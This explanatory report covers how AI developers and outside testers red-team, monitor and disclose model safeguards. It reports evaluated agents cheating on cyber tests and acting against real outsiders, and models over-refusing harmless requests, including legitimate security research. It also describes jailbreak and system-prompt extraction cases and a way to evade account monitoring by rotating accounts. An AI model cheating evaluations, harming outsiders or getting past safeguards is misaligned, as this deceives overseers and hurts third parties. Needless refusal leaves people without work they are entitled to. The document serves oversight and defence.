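Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking, and AISI's attackers have improved along with the defences. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If software does more of the work, an expert may need fewer hours even when the safeguard stays the same.

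In the most recent detailed result, AISI's red-teamers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive cyber work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic had expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. But it had trained them mainly on long agentic tasks, which it considers more useful for widespread abuse than single answers. The result doesn't extend AISI's earlier comparison, because the subject was different and the jailbreak was narrower.

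The cost of an attack is easier to compare with a threat model than the time it takes. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. An amateur in RAND's lowest class of attacker, with a budget of up to $1,000, could afford to jailbreak either of the first two but might lack the skill.

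### Who tests, with what access, and who pays

Developers use several kinds of tester, who differ in what they can see and whom they depend on:

| Tester | Typical access | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The whole system | Developer | They may have reasons to want the product to pass |
| Hired specialists | Whatever the contract allows | Developer | They may want another contract |
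| Bug bounty participants | Usually the working service | Developer, for valid reports | They may give up early or sell what they find |
| AISI | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | UK taxpayers | Developers can decline |

Anthropic gave AISI the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and let AISI choose its own tests. Hired testers worked on a series of realistic attack tasks. Some used Fable 5, and others used a modified version of an older model with very similar safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

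AISI's work with developers is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic can still publish its own results, but outsiders then have less to compare them with.

### Self-assessment or independent assessment?

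Developers know their systems best and can repair a weakness as soon as they find it. Their own tests are also good for measuring progress. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better, but much weaker evidence about attackers in general, because OpenAI chose the attacks and outsiders cannot judge how hard they were.

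If testers report that they found no problem, the strength of that evidence depends on how long they looked, how skilled they were and what they counted as a problem. The same applies to Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which also depends on what counted as critical.

Testers and developers can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Soon after Fable 5's launch, some people claimed to have bypassed its protections. Anthropic replied that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous material, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Both sides could have been right, since someone can talk a model out of a refusal without defeating the separate classifier. Testers can avoid much of this disagreement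 by defining a breach before they start. They should also check apparent breaches by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because models used as graders make mistakes and attackers can fool them.

Independent testers have less reason to want a product to pass, and they can test several companies' models in the same way, but they often have less access. One objection to the December 2026 reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 was that the reviewers had no access to Anthropic's internal systems. Independent testers may also withhold details. AISI does not name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison, so a hospital cannot use that result to choose a supplier.

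People deciding whether to trust a system should normally give independent evidence more weight than the developer's own, provided the testers had enough access and could publish what they found. A developer's evidence is most convincing when it reflects badly on the developer. For example, Anthropic had little commercial reason to tell customers that AISI had found a jailbreak within hours, so its admission is easy to believe.

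### Turning results into an argument

No single test shows that a safeguard is sufficient. AISI uses the term "safety case" for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025, it published an example about safeguards against misuse.

To take a simple case, a developer might claim that its monitoring will stop an attacker before he or she finds a universal jailbreak. It could support the claim with three findings:

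1. Outside experts needed at least seven hours to find a universal jailbreak.
2. In unannounced trials, monitoring flagged the testers' accounts within two hours.
3. Logs show that staff close flagged accounts within an hour.

On these figures, the attacker loses access after three hours, four hours before they could finish. But an attacker who used three accounts in turn would need each for only two hours and 20 minutes, and could finish before staff closed any of them. The developer therefore also needs to show that monitoring can link accounts belonging to the same person. Writing out the argument reveals this gap, which none of the three tests would have exposed on its own.

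A safety case can also make weak evidence look better organised than it is. Someone other than its author should check it and ask what new result would make the developer withdraw the claim.

### AI tools that find software flaws

In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding software flaws to change what a penetration test can show. In December 2025, AISI still reported low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one of its simulated networks. A year later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a much harder test on a company network whose design had gone through a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that both models beat it.

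AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Even so, the result means that a design review alone provides less assurance, and that a penetration test goes out of date sooner, because the next model may find a route that last year's testers missed. AISI also found that agents' measured ability changes with the amount of computing they can use, so a test that allows little computing can underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

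AI models have become better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave its models known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in a test without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5 turned them into a working attack in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that Astra had found previously unknown flaws during testing and combined them into working attacks.

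Defenders can use the same abilities on their own systems. In July 2026 AISI described using leading models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. Defenders can see the source code and settings, and can repair a flaw before anyone else knows about it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed or were slow to fix.

Access to the best tools is also unequal. Anthropic's block on penetration testing with Fable 5 also prevents a small company that has not been vetted from using the model to test its own website. The restriction mainly gives defenders with early access time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable tool. They have roughly four to seven months, which is how far AISI estimated in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models were behind closed ones in cyber ability.

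Tests that use agents can give misleading results and put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, so testers need to check how an agent got its score. The following month it disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By October it could resume most of its work. A company that uses agents for penetration testing faces the same trade-off, because restricting which machines they can reach protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack.

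## What does secure design change in a system's behaviour, and what is disclosed about it?

Most people who use an AI system will never read its test results, but they notice its security when it ignores an instruction in a document, asks before deleting a file or refuses a request.

Developers set out the behaviour they want in long public documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) both guide the training of the companies' models. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its own, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft covers Microsoft's MAI models but not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft does not yet use the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

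### Whose instructions count

All three documents rank instructions by where they come from:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest authority | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, then OpenAI's own messages | The constitution, then Anthropic's guidelines | The code |
| Next | Developers who build on the model | Operators | Operators |
| Then | Users | Users | Users |
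| No authority by default | Tool results, quoted text | Documents, search results, tool results | Tool results, files, web pages, other AI systems |

If a patient's letter tells a hospital's AI assistant to send out another patient's file, the assistant should treat that sentence only as information about what the letter says. It may mention the request to the clerk but should not carry it out. A user can authorise the assistant to follow instructions in a text, for example by asking it to follow the steps in a manual. This makes the assistant more useful, but it also helps an attacker who has edited the manual.

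OpenAI also wants to stop lower-ranking text, whether an order or a moral argument, from changing how a model interprets higher-ranking rules. If two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. In a 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want models to pursue this goal autonomously. This has a security advantage, because if a model had such a broad goal, an attacker could try to persuade it that breaking a rule would serve that goal.

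Anthropic's ranking is less strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. An earlier text that leaked from Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), included an instruction to doubt claims of special permission that arrive through automated systems. Willison suggested that this training could help explain why Opus resisted prompt injection better than other models, though it remained vulnerable.

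### Asking first, and stopping

Under the Model Spec, models should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft goes into more detail. Under the draft, a model should tell the people in charge before it runs an operation with lasting effects. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it without new authorisation. The model must also never resist shutdown or hide its actions from human auditors.

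A secure system also has to leave some tasks unfinished. Suppose an assistant is handling a mother's letter to a hospital about her son, and the records system blocks access to his record because the letter names only her. An assistant that aimed only to finish the task might look for a clerk's saved password. Under Microsoft's draft, a model should fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Under Anthropic's constitution, it is similarly better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to get around a safeguard. The assistant should therefore tell the clerk that it can't open the record, and the clerk can decide whether to open it.

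These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks in July 2026, and the Model Spec acknowledges that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect it. Hennis advises companies to treat Microsoft's code as evidence rather than as a control.

### A user asks for confidential instructions

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot whose system prompt instructs it to recommend partner hotels first and to keep its instructions confidential. If a customer asks what those instructions are, the chatbot could decline to reveal them or deny having any. Both answers keep their contents secret, but a denial misleads the customer and makes it harder for them to guess that the recommendations favour partner hotels.

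OpenAI's Model Spec lets the chatbot decline to reveal its instructions, and even be vague about them, but not deny that they exist or invent another reason for refusing. Anthropic's constitution also lets Claude decline to share a system prompt, but rules out denying that one exists because Claude should basically never lie. A narrower rule in the constitution, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

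Under Microsoft's draft, operators' policies rank above users' preferences, so the travel company's request for confidentiality would take priority. A separate rule about honesty is needed to decide whether the chatbot may deny having instructions, because the company could ask for a denial too. An auditor who asked the same question would have a stronger claim than the customer, since the draft forbids models from hiding information from auditors.

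Developers differ more in their practice than in their rules. Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, as Lawfare notes. OpenAI does not publish its system instructions, partly because of concerns about security and misuse, according to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*. Even companies that build products on OpenAI's models may not know that OpenAI has added its own messages.

Operators should expect confidential instructions to leak. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that Anthropic had used in training but not published. Anthropic confirmed that the document was genuine and released the full constitution in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). A system prompt is easier to extract than that document because its whole text is in the model's context. System prompts should therefore never contain passwords,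 and OWASP advises developers not to rely on their secrecy for security. If the travel company would be embarrassed to have customers read its instructions, it would do better to change them.

### What caution costs ordinary users

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test of 250 safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals, since the researchers chose every question to be confusing.

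Refusal rates on real traffic are much lower. Anthropic reported rates of 0.38% for its 2025 classifier and 0.05% for its 2026 classifier. At those rates, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about once every 13 days with the 2025 classifier and once every 100 days with the 2026 one.

But refusals are not spread evenly. If the 0.05% all fell on the 1% of users who work in sensitive fields, and they used the model as much as everyone else, 5% of their requests would be refused, or one every working day. If a developer reports only the average, readers can't tell whether a product that works well for almost everyone is nearly useless to a virologist.

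Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate security research. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their websites, often only if the report demonstrates that the flaw is real. Claude Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block help with that demonstration, even when a freelance researcher has permission to test the site. Individuals can't apply for the vetted access levels that allow exploit development, so the researcher would have to write the exploit by hand or use another model. A criminal could use an open-weight model without needing anyone's approval.

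Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* that Microsoft's draft separates defensive cyber research from operational attack capability. The freelancer's request could fall into either category, because the same code that shows a system's owner a flaw can also be used to exploit it against the owner's customers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

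Developers also have to decide how much to tell the public about their defences. The oldest guidance comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design, so that only the key needs to be secret.

The practical reason is that many people have to know a design and replacing it takes years, whereas a key takes only moments to change. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knew every detail of the cipher and tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

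The principle applies directly to many of the controls around a model. A signature check remains just as strong when attackers know how it works, provided they don't have the private key. The same is true of a rule that a records system enforces, or of a physical limit on outbound data. If one of these controls works only while it is secret, its owner should replace it.

Learned models fit the principle less well because they have no small secret that an owner can change. Keeping a safety classifier's weights secret gives real protection. Someone who steals the weights can test a million rewordings on a private machine, without setting off an alarm, and use only the one that works. Without the weights, they have to test on the live service, where each failure may expose their account. The developer can retrain a stolen classifier, but the new version will probably share some of its weaknesses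 because it learns from similar data.

That protection is still a poor basis for security. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in 2025, including checks that were meant to be hidden from attackers. A sensible compromise is to keep a classifier's weights secret but test it as if they had leaked. The developer can also publish the general design, as Anthropic did with its 2026 classifiers. Anthropic also published how much each of the two scores counts towards the final decision.

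### What developers publish and withhold

Large developers publish several kinds of document about security:

| Document | What it usually contains | What the developer usually withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Dangerous abilities to watch for, and the protection each one calls for | Exact settings of the controls |
| System card | Test results and known weaknesses of one model | Working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced |
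| Vulnerability policy | What outsiders may test, and how to report a flaw | Flaws that are still open |
| Incident report | What happened, why, and what has changed | Victims' details, and evidence that would help another attacker |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical risk and uses the rating to choose safeguards. In its constitution, Anthropic promises to be open, for example in system cards, about ways Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

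Anthropic's plans for protecting model weights show how much a company can reveal about its security without giving full details. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that employees would get only temporary access to the weights. Each would have to confirm the request on a physical device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, so a stolen password should not be enough. Anthropic did not publish how long access would last or how many people could approve it. It said it had left out sensitive details to avoid compromising its defences.

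OpenAI's reports on the July 2026 break-in are much more detailed, though about a single failure, and include facts that damage the company. But if California is right that OpenAI had kept most of its other losses of control private, readers had no way of knowing how common such incidents were.

Companies sometimes disclose failures that outsiders could not have found. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The second failure is more important because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

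### What the law makes them disclose

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years so that a court or regulator could later check whether the redaction was honest. However, the exception for secrecy means that a company can also be vague about its reasons for redacting.

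Reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but they must alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU code of practice relies more on disclosure to regulators. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and an unredacted report on each model. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. They have five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including any theft of model weights.

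If someone stole a model but nobody had yet been harmed, a company that signed the EU code would have to report the theft within days, while California's law would not yet require a report.

### The argument over secrecy

Defenders of secrecy point out that attackers need information and have to take risks to get it. A thief who doesn't know the limit on outbound data may set off an alarm by exceeding it. If the developer published the limit, the thief could stay just below it from the start. Publishing a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be worse still, because it would save attackers the work of finding them, which takes the most effort. Some developers also hide their models' reasoning to make the models harder to copy.

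Critics reply that secrecy protects bad security as effectively as good security. Anthropic's redactions in its August 2026 risk report, for example, left outsiders unable to tell whether the gaps were trivial. Buyers can't reward a company for controls that nobody can check, so a rival that spends less can make similar claims. Outsiders also find mistakes that staff have missed, which *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* gives as a reason to publish rules for a model's behaviour.

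Each argument is persuasive about different information. Knowing the exact limit on outbound data would help a thief but is of little use to a customer. The result of an exercise, such as how long hired testers copied data before anyone noticed, is very useful to a customer. Publishing it might also attract thieves to the company with the worst result, but determined attackers can often find weaknesses by trying to break in, and a hospital choosing a supplier cannot. Developers therefore have a good case for withholding settings and unfixed flaws, but a much weaker one for withholding exercise results.

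### Ways to check without publishing everything

In a confidential audit, a developer shows its evidence to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions. Readers have to trust the auditors and know what the developer let them see. METR disclosed the limits on what it could see in its report on the July break-in.

Auditors are more convincing if the company does not choose them alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Employees can also check claims that outsiders can't. In March Anthropic published a policy that gives staff more ways to report breaches of its safety rules and is meant to protect them from retaliation.

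Delaying publication works well for a flaw that the developer can repair. Once the flaw is repaired, a full account helps other companies look for the same mistake and gives attackers little they can use. Delay works less well for weaknesses with no complete repair, such as prompt injection. A company that waited for a complete repair might never publish, so a fixed publication date is safer than a promise to publish once the problem is solved.

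Reports to government can contain details too sensitive for the public, and an agency that receives reports from several companies may notice a pattern that no single company could see. But the collected reports are an attractive target for spies, so the agency needs strong security. Confidential reports do little for customers unless the agency acts on them or publishes a useful summary. California's summary will leave out companies' names, so customers may learn from it that thefts are increasing but not which supplier to avoid.

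In coordinated disclosure, an outsider who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publishes. After Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to repeat its training data, they told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The deadline gives the developer time to act without letting it delay publication forever.

The process for disclosing vulnerabilities came from ordinary software, where one company usually owns the faulty code. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies, so the finder has to tell all of them. If one company repairs its filter before the others, the repair may reveal the method to the other companies' customers. Disclosure is harder still for an open-weight model, because its developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Early warning can help those users add their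 own filters, but a full description of the attack might put them at risk for as long as they use the model.

Researchers also need permission to test a system. Many terms of use forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach and could lose their account. With a good vulnerability policy, the developer removes that risk by listing the tests it allows and promising not to punish people who follow the policy. Without such a promise, some researchers will publish anonymously or keep quiet, and the developer will learn about the flaw after someone has exploited it.
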